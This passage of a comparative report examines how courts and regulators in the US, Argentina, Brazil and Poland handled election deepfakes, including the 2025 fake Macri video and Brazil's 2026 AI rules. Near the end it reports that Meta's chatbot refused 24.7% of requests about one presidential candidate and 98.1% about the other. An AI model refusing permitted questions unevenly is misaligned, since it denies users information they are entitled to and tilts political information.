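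After the election, the hearing officer, Macon Cowles, agreed that the notice was inadequate but dismissed the case because the law exempts satire. The law does not define the term, so he had to decide what it meant. As Focal News reported, the Elections Division had argued that the video was political advocacy and did not parody anything Kipp had said or done.

As in Ohio, officials made a preliminary finding against the speaker before the vote, but no final decision. Driehaus withdrew his Ohio complaint before a final decision, and Kipp's complaint ended in the institute's favour. The institute made the video to oppose Proposition NN, a tax measure that voters approved on 3 November. There is no evidence that the September finding affected the result, but the state's public position during the last weeks of the campaign was that the video broke the law.

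In Texas, Dan Patrick's campaign used AI to show his opponent, Vikki Goodwin, at a football game in a shirt reading "taxes" instead of "Texas". Goodwin filed her criminal complaint in September. Walker reports that the campaign later removed the advertisements, which a spokesperson called "obvious parody". This is the closest any of these candidates came to getting an advertisement removed, but it is not known whether the complaint caused the removal. The campaign might also have acted because of criticism or because it had finished using the advertisements.

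The three candidates who complained in Montana got no relief from the regulator, and the committee they complained about won an injunction. Joseph Chaplik, the Arizona congressional candidate, was still waiting for a hearing less than a week before his primary. Jessica Bichler, a candidate for North Carolina's senate, could send only a lawyer's letter about her opponent's AI advertisements, because her state has no law against them.

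| Case | Filed | Decision | Days taken | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge to California's AB 2839 | 17 September 2024 | Law blocked, 2 October 2024 | 15 | 34 days before the election |
| Challenge to Minnesota's law | 27 September 2024 | Injunction refused, 10 January 2025 | 105 | After the election |
| Challenge to Montana's law | 6 May 2026 | Law blocked for the plaintiffs, 16 September 2026 | 133, or 61 from the request for an injunction | 48 days before the election |
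| Complaint under Montana's law | 20 April 2026 | Regulator announced dismissal, 20 August 2026 | 122 | After the primary |
| Complaint under Colorado's law | 5 August 2026 | Dismissed; reported 25 November 2026 | No more than 112 | After the election |

The table compares different kinds of proceeding, since the two complaints went to regulators and the three challenges went to federal judges. California's 15 days were also exceptional. Even so, challengers have some lasting advantages. They can prepare their case in advance and choose when to file, and the defendant is a state government that cannot hide or avoid being served. The main dispute usually concerns the wording of the law, which a judge can assess without finding out who made a video or what they knew.

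A candidate has to establish those facts after the fake appears. Colorado's law, as first proposed in the Colorado General Assembly's *HB24-1147* (2024), would have required a candidate who sued to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the publisher knew the content was deceptive or recklessly ignored that possibility. This requirement protects people who make honest mistakes and makes the law more likely to survive a challenge, but it is very hard to meet in a few days.

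Arizona's court declarations avoid some of this conflict because they do not stop anyone from speaking, so the objection to prior restraint is much weaker. No candidate is known to have obtained one before a vote.

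## Buenos Aires 2025 and the removal order issued within four hours

In May 2025, the night before a vote, a party in Buenos Aires obtained a removal order against a deepfake in less than four hours. Argentina had no law on election deepfakes, so the city's electoral tribunal relied on its general power to protect the election.

The city voted on Sunday 18 May for 30 seats in its legislature. Two parties on the right were competing for many of the same voters. Silvia Lospennato led the list of Buenos Aires Primero, an alliance built around PRO, the party of former president Mauricio Macri. Manuel Adorni, the presidential spokesman, led the list of La Libertad Avanza, the party of President Javier Milei.

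### The night of 17 May

Late on Saturday afternoon, during the electoral silence, pro-Milei accounts began to spread a video just over a minute long, according to El Cronista's *La última trampa libertaria*. In it, an AI-generated Macri said he had withdrawn Lospennato's candidacy to keep Kirchnerism, the main left-wing current of Peronism, from winning, and asked people to vote for Adorni. A column in the Buenos Aires Times, *From ‘Caputito’ to ‘Fat Dan’* (2025), traced the first post to Franco Buoniconto, an influencer close to Milei's strategist Santiago Caputo.

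Other fakes seemed to confirm the story. A second video appeared to show Lospennato announcing that she was withdrawing. One user posted a forged article from the newspaper La Nación under a real reporter's byline, and another posted an invented screenshot from its television channel. The account that posted the forged article had only 18 followers, but "Milei Emperador", an account that many people attribute to Caputo, shared it. These details come from La Nación's own report, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Libertarian accounts spread fake news and a fake video of Mauricio Macri* (2025).

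Macri denied the video on X at 22:14, according to the posting time encoded in the post's identifier. Lawyers for Buenos Aires Primero complained to the tribunal 43 minutes later, at 22:57. The tribunal found the video on nine X accounts. Its three judges signed the order between 02:43 and 02:48, and the court's system stamped it at 02:49, according to the Tribunal Electoral's *Jarvis, Ezequiel Edgardo sobre causas electorales* (2025). The tribunal thus issued the order 3 hours and 52 minutes after the complaint.

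X had two hours from the moment it was notified to delete the posts, with no extension. The tribunal left the complainants to draft and deliver the official letter. At nearly three o'clock on a Sunday morning, the party's lawyers therefore still had to write the letter and make sure a foreign company received it. The polls opened at 08:00, so they had to notify X by 06:00 for the deadline to pass before voting began. It is not known when they notified X.

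The order covered only the posts that the complainants had identified on X, not other platforms, private messages or new copies. It set no penalty for missing the deadline. The nine accounts did not include Milei Emperador, an account attributed to Caputo, although El Cronista reported that it had helped spread the video.

Besides removal, the lawyers had asked the tribunal to obtain from the platforms the details of whoever posted the video, and to warn La Libertad Avanza not to endorse the video or benefit from it. The tribunal did neither. It sent the file to prosecutors, because the city's constitution limits judges to deciding disputes that others bring. It also confirmed that Lospennato was still a candidate and arranged to publish the decision on its website, where voters could read the correction whether or not X obeyed.

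### Why the tribunal could decide so quickly

The tribunal could check the video's claim that Lospennato had withdrawn against its own files. A candidate who withdraws must notify the electoral authorities, and she had not done so. Macri had also denied the video from his verified account. The judges therefore found it false, and apparently AI-generated, without an expert report. Argentine law requires only a preliminary degree of certainty at this stage, much less than the "clear and convincing evidence" standard in Arizona and California.

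The May complaint was also specific, with links, an identified false statement and a request to delete particular posts. In April the same Tribunal Electoral (2025) had criticised another party for copying out social media posts by Buenos Aires Primero candidates without explaining exactly which conduct broke the law.

The judges could issue their order to X directly, so they did not have to find out who had made the video or what the people sharing it knew. In an American court, Section 230 would ordinarily have been an obstacle to such an order. The tribunal also worked through a Saturday night and authorised notice outside business hours, whereas Arizona's two-day deadline excludes weekends.

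The tribunal acted quickly partly because it did not hear the other side. The order records no response from X or the account holders, and the judges did not consider whether the video was satire. Lawand (2026), in *Inteligencia artificial y propaganda electoral digital*, credits the tribunal with a test for telling satire from disinformation, but the order contains no such test. Not hearing the other side carried little risk here because the candidacy was a matter of record, but it would be much more dangerous if the facts were in doubt.

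### If the fake had been a private recording

The tribunal's files could not have refuted a fake of a secretly recorded conversation about buying votes, like the Slovak clip. A denial from the person supposedly recorded would have been weak evidence, because politicians also have reason to deny genuine recordings. People also wrongly call genuine material fake. Later in 2025, social media users accused La Libertad Avanza of using AI to enlarge the crowd in pictures of a rally, but the fact-checking organisation Chequeado found that the pictures were real, according to *Quinto panorama anti desinformación de cara a las elecciones legislativas* (2025).

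Fact-checkers can often expose an altered recording by finding the original, but a voice generated entirely by AI has no original, so they have to rely on technical analysis. When a fake video of another candidate, Jorge Taiana, appeared that October, the detection service Hive Moderation gave a 75% probability that AI had made it, according to Particle.news' *Argentina Opens Two Probes Into AI Deepfakes Targeting Taiana and Macri*. Even if that figure is well calibrated, a court that ordered removal at 75% would suppress a genuine recording in one case out of four.

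A court can also restrict a recording without deciding whether it is genuine. This can be quick, but it blocks a genuine recording as easily as a fake one. In September 2025 the Juzgado Civil y Comercial Federal 5 (2025), a federal civil court, lifted an injunction over leaked audio attributed to Karina Milei, the president's sister. She had lost interest in pursuing the case, partly because the government had filed a criminal complaint, and she noted that foreign media had already broadcast audio attributed to her.

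If the case had involved a private recording, the Buenos Aires judges would probably have had to either wait for experts, which would have delayed the decision until after the polls opened, or take the complainants' word. Taking their word would have let any politician remove an embarrassing recording on the eve of a vote by calling it fake.

### Whether X complied and how many people saw the video

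It is not known whether or when X deleted the posts. The public prosecutors separately asked X's San Francisco office to "immediately eliminate" the Macri video and to preserve IP addresses and other data, according to the Buenos Aires Herald's *Mauricio Macri denounces deepfake AI videos spread by pro-Milei trolls*. Their list of accounts did include Milei Emperador. The outcome of that request is also unknown.

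The best-known estimate of the audience, more than 14 million views, comes from the explanatory notes to a bill in the Cámara de Diputados, *Prevención contra la desinformación electoral con inteligencia artificial*. The notes do not give the source of the count or list the posts it covers, though the same paragraph cites a La Nación article of 20 May. Paula Oliveto, one of the six deputies who signed the bill, had run against both Lospennato and Adorni in the city election.

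Lawand gives a much lower figure of 500,000 views by the time the tribunal acted, also without a source. Both figures could be right if one covers a single post on Saturday night and the other covers every copy over several days. Neither measures how many voters were reached. About 2.5 million people were eligible to vote in the city, so 14 million views would have to include many repeat viewings and many people who lived elsewhere.

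Most of the early views had probably happened before X had to act. If the video began to spread at about 18:00, nearly 11 hours had passed by 04:49, the earliest possible deadline. If its views declined with the half-life measured for tweets, from under 1% to about 14% of the first day's views were still to come, depending on the decay curve. The true share may have been higher, because many voters were asleep and would have looked at their phones again before voting.

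Adorni won the election, narrowly ahead of the Peronist candidate, Leandro Santoro, and well ahead of Lospennato. Nobody has measured how many votes the video changed.

### How the video's defenders answered

La Libertad Avanza denied involvement, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Milei, Macri exchange insults as fake AI video angers PRO* (2025). Milei called Macri a "crybaby" as he went to vote. Adorni said that false videos of him had circulated too, and that blaming a rival party for them was regrettable. The security minister, Patricia Bullrich, also sided with the party, according to La Nación's *Patricia Bullrich respaldó a LLA tras el video falso*.

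The government was not united. Its cabinet chief, Guillermo Francos, said that using AI in this way was wrong and that those responsible had to be found, according to La Voz de San Justo's *Francos, sobre el video falso de Macri* (2025). He added that Macri should present any proof he had of who was behind the video.

Milei later defended the video as free expression and said "it was clear it was a joke". The clip's poor quality gives this some support, since the imitation of Macri spoke stiffly and unnaturally. But nothing in the script was obviously comic, and a joke would not have needed a forged newspaper article to back it up. After the election, a different AI video, which showed Macri giving up the leadership of PRO to return to the football club Boca Juniors, was labelled as a meme made with AI. The people who posted the withdrawal video could have labelled it the same way.

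The free-speech argument is also weaker for this video than for most political deepfakes. The tribunal only had to decide whether a candidate was still running, not judge anyone's opinions or character. When Judge Mendez ruled against California's law, he thought a narrower statute could ban lies about voting procedure, and a lie about who is on the ballot is similar to those.

### A suit for general protection

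On 4 August 2025, 83 days before the national legislative election of 26 October, the constitutional lawyer Andrés Gil Domínguez asked a federal court to order the government to act against deepfakes of candidates. His proposals included fast removal, compulsory labels, penalties for malicious accounts and a digital right of reply.

He had filed an *amparo*, an accelerated suit to protect constitutional rights. Three days later the judge found that it did not qualify for the special electoral version and gave the government five days to respond. In a reply added to the case file on 20 August, the government argued that it lacked the power to adopt the measures, that Gil Domínguez had shown only a hypothetical injury, and that too little time remained before the election, which was then 67 days away.

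The objection about time is partly fair, since compulsory labels and new penalties would have needed legislation, but it is less convincing for simpler steps, such as telling platforms whom to contact in an emergency. Together, the government's arguments would leave a voter with no good time to sue, because the harm is hypothetical until a fake appears, and by then it is too late to prevent the harm.

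The federal prosecutor supported the suit on 29 September, 27 days before the vote. He recommended modest measures, which are set out in *Gil Dominguez, Andres c/ Poder Ejecutivo Nacional* (González, 2025). The government would report on its public information campaigns, make sure that platforms knew Argentine election law, and receive a suggestion to join a voluntary code on digital campaigning that X, TikTok and Google had already signed. None of these measures would have removed a particular fake. It is not known how the judge ruled.

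Congress has been slower still. A bill introduced in the Cámara de Diputados (2025) after the Macri video would give platforms 48 hours to remove a reported fake and require a warning label in the meantime. If someone had reported the Macri video when the party complained, that deadline would have expired on Monday night, after the election. The bill that cites 14 million views endorses the tribunal's two-hour order instead. Neither bill had become law by mid-2026, according to Lawand, who contrasts Argentina with Brazil, where the electoral court can write such rules itself.

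### A prosecution over videos from 2021

Criminal law has moved far more slowly than the tribunal. Before Argentina's September 2021 primaries, two Facebook advertisements made Mario Negri, then seeking a Senate nomination in Córdoba, appear to admit demanding part of his employees' salaries to pay for his campaign. According to the prosecutor, someone had combined Negri's voice from an old interview with questions journalists had asked a different politician. As far as is known, this was ordinary audio editing rather than AI.

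The case reached the country's highest electoral court, the Cámara Nacional Electoral, almost four years later. On 15 July 2025, the court upheld the indictment of a media agency employee in *Villaver, M. V. s/infracción ley 19.945* (2025). The employee, Villaver, says she only opened the advertising account and then handed control to a client. The judges found enough evidence for the case to continue, but an indictment is not a finding of guilt. They also told investigators to look for other people who might be responsible. No trial or verdict is known.

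Using deception to induce someone to vote a certain way or to abstain carries between two months and two years in prison. The offence is complete once the deception is under way, so prosecutors do not have to show that any voter changed their mind, but they still have to identify the culprit and prove intent. Meta's advertising archive recorded between 750,000 and 850,000 impressions for the two advertisements together.

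### The fakes of October 2025

The tactic continued after the tribunal's order. On 26 October, the day of the national election, another fake video of Macri was circulating. PRO and La Libertad Avanza had by then become allies, and this time the fake Macri asked people to abandon them for a third party, Provincias Unidas. He asked for their votes "tomorrow", which suggests that the video's makers had planned to release it the day before the election. La Nación's *Elecciones legislativas* (2025) explains that Chequeado traced the footage to a 2015 campaign advertisement.

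In the days before the same election, the fake Taiana video showed him announcing his withdrawal as a candidate for Congress. According to Particle.news, judicial authorities opened separate investigations into the Taiana and Macri videos, and the Cámara Nacional Electoral said publicly that the choices on the ballot had not changed. No removal order is known in either case. A statement from the electoral authority may be a better first response to a false withdrawal than a removal order, since it needs no cooperation from a platform and also reaches people who saw a copy elsewhere.

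### Timeline of the Buenos Aires case

| Event | Buenos Aires, 2025 |
|---|---|
| First post | 17 May, late afternoon; exact hour not known |
| Public denial | 17 May, 22:14, by Macri on X |
| Complaint | 17 May, 22:57 |
| Order | 18 May, 02:49, 3 hours 52 minutes after the complaint |
| Deadline for X | Two hours after notification; hour of notification not known |
| Removal | Not known |
| Polls open | 18 May, 08:00 |

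## Brazil's electoral court and its removal orders, 2024 to 2026

Brazil's electoral courts have had specific rules on AI in campaigns since 2024, whereas the Buenos Aires tribunal that ordered X to delete the fake Macri video had only its general power to protect the election. For 2026, the Brazilian courts added a three-day ban before each vote on new AI-generated content showing candidates or other public figures, even if the content is harmless and labelled. The ban first applied in the October 2026 general election, when President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Senator Flávio Bolsonaro met in a run-off.

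### A court that writes campaign rules

Brazil has a separate branch of the judiciary for elections, which registers candidates, organises the voting, counts the votes and hears disputes. The Tribunal Superior Eleitoral (TSE) heads this branch. Its seven members are three Supreme Court justices, two judges from the Superior Court of Justice and two lawyers. The TSE hears complaints about presidential campaigns, while regional electoral courts and local electoral judges deal with other races.

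The TSE also writes the detailed campaign rules, known as resolutions, and must adopt them by 5 March of an election year. For 2026 it published drafts, invited comments and held public hearings in early February. It adopted Resolution 23.755, on campaign advertising, on 2 March.

When someone files a complaint about campaign material, electoral law gives the accused person or company 48 hours to reply and the judge another 24 hours to decide. In urgent cases the judge can order removal before hearing from the accused. The procedure does not allow expert reports or complex technical evidence, so complainants must supply their proof at the start, according to TSE's *Representação nº 0602746-69.2026.6.00.0000* (2026), a judge's opinion in a case against Meta.

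According to slides from TRE-MT, the regional electoral court of Mato Grosso, judges can also act against falsehoods about the voting system without a complaint. When they do, they must follow the full TSE's earlier decisions on the same matter. This power protects the election itself, so a candidate shown in a fake normally has to complain before a judge can act.

### The 2024 ban on deepfakes

Resolution 23.732, adopted in February 2024, requires campaigns to label AI-generated images, audio and video. It also bans deepfakes that harm or favour a candidate, even if they are labelled. Its definition of a deepfake is wider than the usual one and covers any audio or video digitally generated or manipulated to create, replace or alter the image or voice of a living, dead or fictional person, even with that person's consent. A candidate who breaks the ban can lose the candidacy or, if elected,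 the seat.

The ban covers flattering deepfakes too, so it avoids the one-sidedness that Judge Mendez criticised in California's law. Electoral lawyers quoted by the legal site Migalhas objected that the 2024 rules treat deepfakes differently from other AI-generated content that can do the same harm.

A removal order normally has to identify the address of each post and give the platform at least 24 hours, although a judge can shorten this in exceptional circumstances. Even if a judge ruled the moment a post appeared, a platform that took the full 24 hours to remove it would prevent almost no views on Facebook and about 44% of views on Instagram, based on the half-lives that Schneider and Rizoiu cite. In October 2022, ten days before the presidential run-off, the TSE had already set shorter deadlines for falsehoods about the voting process. Platforms then faced hourly fines after two hours,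 or after one hour close to polling day.

The 2024 rules also make platforms jointly liable if they fail to remove certain material "immediately", including unlabelled AI content. The word is ambiguous, according to *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet*, a technical note from three Brazilian civil society groups (Boselli, Nóbrega et al., 2026). The time for removal could start when someone publishes the post, when the platform learns that it is illegal, when a user complains or when a court issues an order. Unless it starts with a court order, platforms have to judge the material themselves instead of waiting for a court.

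In June 2025, Brazil's Supreme Court ruled that platforms can generally be liable for illegal posts once someone notifies them, even without a court order, but it left the TSE's electoral rules in place. In the United States, Section 230 shields platforms from comparable liability.

Most removal orders cover only the posts they list, a weakness that Resolution 23.755 addressed. A platform that knows of an order must now also remove identical or substantially equivalent copies without waiting for a new order. The judge can alert other platforms so they can act too. The Buenos Aires order had neither feature.

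### The last 72 hours

The new ban covers synthetic content that uses the image, voice or statements of a candidate or public figure. Nobody may publish, repost or pay to promote new content of this kind from 72 hours before the end of voting until 24 hours after it. Polls closed at 17:00 Brasília time on Sunday 4 October 2026, so on a literal reading the ban for the first round ran from 17:00 on Thursday until 17:00 on Monday. Boselli and colleagues presume the TSE wanted to prevent a repeat of the Buenos Aires video.

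During those four days, a complainant only has to show that the content is new, that someone made or altered it with AI, and that it depicts a candidate or public figure. The complainant does not have to show that the content is false, could mislead anyone or lacks a label, and the poster cannot defend it as satire or point to a disclaimer. A Brazilian judge can therefore skip these arguments, which took months in California and Colorado.

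The ban works best when the use of AI is obvious or admitted. Its simpler test helps less with a supposed secret recording. If a clip like the Slovak one appeared on the Friday before a Brazilian election, the judge would not need to decide whether the politician had planned to buy votes, but would still need to determine whether AI had made the recording, which in such a case is almost the same as deciding whether it is genuine.

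The 2026 ban also does not cover deception that does not involve AI. On the evening of 4 October 2024, two days before São Paulo's mayoral election, the candidate Pablo Marçal posted a forged medical report linking his rival Guilherme Boulos to cocaine use. An electoral judge ordered its removal the next day. As far as is known, the report was forged without AI, so the ban would not have applied to it.

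The ban's length matches the courts' timetable, which allows 48 hours for a reply and 24 for a decision, or 72 in total. If a fake is posted before the ban begins, a court has just enough time for an ordinary ruling before voting ends, though not before it starts. If it is posted later, there is too little time for an ordinary ruling, and the simpler test applies. The TSE is not known to have given this as its reason for the ban's length.

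Someone can avoid the ban by posting a fake on the Thursday morning before the election. The general prohibition on deepfakes still applies, but a court has to work through harder questions to enforce it. With Instagram's half-life of 20 hours, the post would get just over 90% of its views before the polls opened on Sunday.

### What counts as a deepfake

Read literally, the 2024 resolution's general prohibition covered any AI-generated image or voice used to help or harm a candidate, even in an obvious cartoon. It could also be read more narrowly, as covering only material that people could mistake for a genuine recording. Boselli and colleagues noted that the electoral courts had not settled on either reading and that the 2026 resolution did not change the definition. In July, Correio Braziliense (2026) published an interview that still described the prohibition as absolute.

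The TSE chose the narrower reading of "deepfake" on 1 September, 33 days before the first round and about two weeks after official campaigning began. The case concerned an AI-generated version of former president Jair Bolsonaro that appeared at the convention for his son Flávio's candidacy. According to Meio News' *TSE define condições para conteúdo de IA ser considerado deepfake* (2026), the court decided that a deepfake must be realistic enough to pass for a real recording and intended to alter a person's image or voice.

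The prohibition also applies only to electoral advertising. Most of the judges thought the convention appearance was not advertising (Terra, *TSE define critérios para deepfake em campanha, mas não vê ilícito*, 2026), so Flávio's party, the PL, was not punished (Coura, *TSE define critérios para alcance de deepfake e livra PL de punição*, 2026). This may leave a gap, because convention footage can reach voters online just as an advertisement can.

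The ruling could affect more than 50 other cases, according to Jornal de Brasília's *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes e pode impactar mais de 50 ações* (2026). Some involved videos that simulated political endorsements, and others involved opinion polls that did not exist. The new definition affects these differently:

- A realistic fake endorsement in an advertisement is still a banned deepfake.
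- An obvious cartoon of a candidate is no longer a deepfake, but it still needs a label.
- An invented poll may not imitate anyone, so it is probably not a deepfake. It could still break a separate rule against fabricated content that spreads falsehoods and could harm the fairness of the election, which a guide by federal prosecutors, MPF (2026), sets out.

It is not known how the courts decided these cases.

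The narrower definition protects more satire, but it is slower to apply. Under the literal reading, a judge only had to decide whether someone had used AI to create a person's image or voice. Now the judge must also assess, within days and without an expert, how realistic the result is, and reasonable people can disagree about that.

The ruling also gave the 72-hour ban a clearer purpose. Boselli and colleagues had noted that the ban seemed redundant, since the deepfake prohibition already appeared to outlaw the same material all year. But the 72-hour ban refers to "synthetic content", not deepfakes, so its wording also covers unrealistic material. If courts follow that wording, a labelled AI cartoon is lawful on the Wednesday before a vote but unlawful on the Friday. The TSE is not known to have confirmed this reading.

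The court settled the definition so late that campaigns had already planned their advertising, and lower courts had begun deciding complaints, without knowing what the prohibition covered. Uncertainty continued after the ruling. On 29 September, five days before the first round, Archegas (2026) reported in *Como a Justiça Eleitoral está aplicando as novas regras de IA?* on a project that had found unprecedented interpretations of the AI rules and difficulties in applying them.

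### The record of the 2026 election

By 1 October 2026, the electoral courts had received 9,571 cases about disinformation and irregular digital advertising, nearly three times as many as in the same period of 2022. Spagnuolo (2026), in *Processos sobre desinformação e propaganda digital triplicam nas eleições de 2026*, calculated that these cases made up 11.4% of all election cases, up from 4.1%. These shares imply about 84,000 election cases in each year, so the overall caseload changed little, but far more of it concerned online content, which can spread before a judge rules.

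Most of these cases did not involve deepfakes. The election observatory at CEDIS-IDP, a research centre in Brasília, and the legal search company Jusbrasil found 403 decisions about deepfakes since 2020, according to Correio do Povo's *Decisões sobre deepfakes na Justiça Eleitoral crescem 356% em 2026* (2026). Decisions rose by 356% in 2026. The study does not measure how many deepfakes circulated or how many were removed. One video can lead to several decisions, and some of the growth probably reflects the new rules, which gave candidates more grounds to complain.

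Many fakes probably never reached a judge. VigIA, a project by the fact-checking agency Lupa, examined 920 pieces of AI content from the campaign and classified 554 as deepfakes (Jornal de Brasília, *Deepfakes dominam publicações com IA nas eleições, aponta Lupa*, 2026). That is more deepfakes in one campaign than the courts had ruled on in more than five years, although Lupa may define the term more broadly than the TSE. Most of the posts lacked the required label.

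In the presidential race alone, the TSE had registered 804 cases about technology by 21 October, four days before the run-off. Meio News' *TSE bate recorde com 804 ações na reta final do 2º turno* (2026) compared this with 325 in 2022 and 388 in 2018. No final total is known.

A Brazilian newspaper reviewed the TSE's public notices and by mid-September had found 41 decisions involving Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro, according to *Mídia* (2026), a summary by the Russian state news agency Sputnik Brasil. Some of the decisions concerned the same material on different platforms. The TSE had removed a synthetic video in which Jair Bolsonaro appeared to ask people to vote for Lula, and montages that placed Flávio in invented scenes with Daniel Vorcaro, a former banker.

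The TSE did not grant every request. It allowed Lula's campaign to keep material about Flávio's relationship with Vorcaro because the material was based on real events and was legitimate criticism. But it also acted against accurate statements that were misleading. It had one advertisement withdrawn that presented Flávio as accused of money laundering without mentioning that the investigation had been closed in 2022. A deadline of a few days is harder to justify for these disputes, because a judge has to decide what a fair account of the facts would include.

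The typical times to order and removal in 2026 are not known, and there is no known hour-by-hour record of any deepfake case from the campaign. Experts quoted in the newspaper's review said that posts could reach thousands of people before a judge ruled. The total number of cases shows that candidates could use the system, whereas no American candidate is known to have successfully used a similar one before a vote. It does not show that the orders arrived early enough to matter.

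The heaviest penalties will come much later. Meio News reported that the TSE had accepted 12 investigations into abuse of power in the 2026 campaign, which could cost politicians their office or their right to stand. Lawyers close to the campaigns expected rulings nearer to the 2030 election.

### Broad bans, the burden of proof and the court's power

The 72-hour ban covers a lot of harmless speech. A candidate cannot publish a new AI-animated advertisement during that period, even one that shows only the candidate and carries a prominent label. An American court would probably strike down such a rule, since Mendez objected even to compulsory labels on satire.

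The TSE defends prevention as necessary because removal comes too late. Coutinho (2026) reported in *TSE aposta em cooperação com plataformas e restrições a conteúdo sintético* that TSE judge Floriano de Azevedo Marques had argued for preventive measures against deepfakes and the manipulation of voters. Borges gives this position some support in *A possibilidade de remoção de conteúdos desinformativos pelas plataformas digitais*, which concluded that Brazil's electoral courts have fast procedures but cannot keep up with social media through rulings alone.

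Kaiser (2026) objected in *Inteligência artificial e democracia* that a formal ban is not enough when content circulates faster than the courts can respond. The ban saves time only if platforms remove the material themselves or judges apply the simpler test quickly.

Another new rule lets a judge reverse the burden of proof if proving digital manipulation would be excessively difficult for the complainant. The person responsible for the content must then prove that it is lawful, explain how and at which stages they used AI, and show that the information is true. The judge must give reasons for reversing the burden.

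Letting judges require publishers to prove that a clip is not AI-generated could help the victim of a convincing voice clone, but Boselli and colleagues warn that politicians could use it against genuine material. Someone who films a candidate on a phone may have no technical record to prove that they did not use AI, and someone who reposts a clip may not know how it was made. AI detectors make too many mistakes to settle the matter. If a damaging but genuine recording appeared on the Friday before a Sunday vote, its subject could call it AI-generated and ask the judge to make the publisher prove otherwise, and the publisher might be unable to do so in time.

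In the last days of a campaign, the safeguards for people whose posts a platform has removed are weaker than they look. They can ask a court to restore a post, but they have to show that it was lawful. The platform must explain a removal and allow an appeal, but Boselli and colleagues read this duty as limited to certain kinds of paid promotion. An appeal that succeeds only after the election is of little use.

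Critics also object that the TSE holds so much power. It writes and interprets the rules, orders removals and fines those who disobey. Its members include justices of the Supreme Court, which can review its decisions. According to Sputnik Brasil, individual judges ordered most of the removals in the presidential race. This saves time, but it lets one judge decide what voters see.

The court can answer that it consulted the public on the rules and that the full court can overturn an individual judge. The September ruling also shows that it is willing to narrow its own prohibition. In July 2026 it drew attention to a public database of its full-court decisions on disinformation, which TSE (2026) describes as a way to make its work more transparent. These are real checks, but the full court mostly reviews cases and publishes its decisions after a removal has taken effect.

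### Making platforms comply

Brazil has shown that it will block an entire platform. In August 2024 X closed its Brazilian office after refusing to obey orders to block accounts under investigation for attacks on democratic institutions. On 28 August Alexandre de Moraes, a Supreme Court justice, gave the company 24 hours to name a legal representative in Brazil. He suspended X nationwide on 30 August, and a panel of five justices, including Moraes, unanimously upheld the suspension three days later.

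X eventually blocked the accounts, appointed a representative and paid its fines. Moraes let it return on 8 October, two days after the first round of that year's municipal elections. The Supreme Court, not the TSE, had ordered the suspension, which did not concern deepfakes. But the suspension made later threats against platforms credible, whereas the Buenos Aires order set no penalty. It also meant that roughly 20 million users could not lawfully use X for the last five weeks before the vote, although most of them had done nothing wrong. Moraes had been president of the TSE until that June, which added to complaints about how few people held such power.

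For the 2026 election, the TSE first sought the platforms' cooperation, signing agreements with them in July to counter disinformation. Its president, Kassio Nunes Marques, called for a clear division of responsibilities between the court and the companies, according to the TSE's *Eleições 2026* (2026). Resolution 23.755 also requires platforms that sell political advertising to draw up compliance plans with measurable targets and deadlines. Boselli and colleagues point out that a platform can avoid this duty by not selling such ads, and that the rule does not clearly require companies to publish their plans.

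Despite the agreements, Lula's coalition complained that Meta was restricting the reach of the coalition's posts and failing to enforce the rules on AI content. The TSE issued 17 urgent instructions for Meta to follow until the end of the run-off. Among other things, the company had to block new synthetic content during the period when it was banned, check the labels on 1,204 posts, repair its system for labelling AI content and investigate 255 accounts that the coalition considered inauthentic.

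After the run-off, Judge Marco Aurélio Bellizze found that Meta had complied late and only in part. Meta had checked the 1,204 posts and restored the coalition's advertising account, but it had investigated the suspicious accounts after the deadline and had never filed a progress report due within 48 hours. It had not proved that it had fixed its labelling system or switched off paid promotion in time. Meta's own data showed that its chatbot had refused 24.7% of requests about one candidate and 98.1% of those about the other before the company corrected it.

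Bellizze proposed a fine of R$7.5 million, for three days at R$500,000 and six at R$1 million. He found no proof that Meta meant to favour either candidate, and said the quick procedure was too limited to establish this. It is not known whether the full court adopted his opinion, or how many synthetic posts Meta blocked during the banned period. The fine is small for a company of Meta's size, so a possible suspension like X's is probably a stronger reason to obey.

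### Timeline of the Meta case

| Event | Brazil, 2026 |
|---|---|
| First post | Not applicable; the case concerned many posts and Meta's own systems |
| Complaint | Before the run-off; date not known |
| Order | Before the run-off; 17 urgent instructions, later endorsed by the full court; date not known |
| Ban on new synthetic content begins | 22 October, 17:00, counting back from the close of voting |
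| Polling | 25 October (run-off) |
| Ban ends | 26 October, 17:00 |
| Removal | Number and time of removals not known; Meta followed the instructions late and in part |
| Penalty | R$7.5 million, proposed after the run-off; final decision not known |

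## Courts that must rule within 24 or 48 hours in Poland and France

Polish courts have 24 hours to rule on a false campaign claim, and a French judge has 48. Brazil's ordinary procedure allows 72. Poland's procedure dates from 1998 and France's from 2018, and neither law mentions AI. Polish courts have granted orders quickly, sometimes without properly examining the defendant's evidence, but there is no known French order.

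### Poland's 24-hour procedure

Article 111 of Poland's *Election Code* covers campaign material that contains untrue information. Only a candidate or the representative of an affected electoral committee, the body that runs a campaign, can apply to the court. In the Slovak case, Michal Šimečka could have used such a procedure, but the journalist Monika Tódová could not.

In Poland, a regional court must rule within 24 hours of the application. The losing side then has 24 hours to appeal, and the court of appeal has another 24 to decide. Its decision takes effect immediately. Augustyniak, Bernaczyk and Kaczmarek-Templin (2025), in *Unseen Influence*, calculate that no more than 72 hours should pass between the application and enforcement.

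The court can ban further distribution, confiscate the material, and order a correction, a published reply or an apology. It can also make the defendant pay up to 100,000 złoty (about €25,000) to a charity.

Poland's Election Code defines electoral material as a recorded public message that comes from an electoral committee and relates to the election. Article 111 also covers electioneering, which is publicly encouraging people to vote in a particular way, and anyone can do it. A deepfake from an unknown account would have to count as electioneering for the article to apply.

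Polish courts have read this term inconsistently. In 2014 the court of appeal in Łódź held that Article 111 covered all statements made during a campaign and in connection with the election, including attacks on a candidate. A court in Kraków read it more narrowly when Daniel Obajtek, a former head of the oil company Orlen, sued the news site Onet. According to Radio Kraków's *Krakowski sąd oddalił pozew Daniela Obajtka*, the court found that Onet's article was not electioneering, partly because no candidate had commissioned it and it did not suggest how to vote. A fake secret recording like the Slovak clip also does not tell anyone how to vote, so the narrower reading could exclude it.

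### A case from start to finish

In August 2023 the opposition party Civic Platform used an AI imitation of Prime Minister Mateusz Morawiecki's voice in a campaign video. There is no known Article 111 ruling on that video or any other deepfake.

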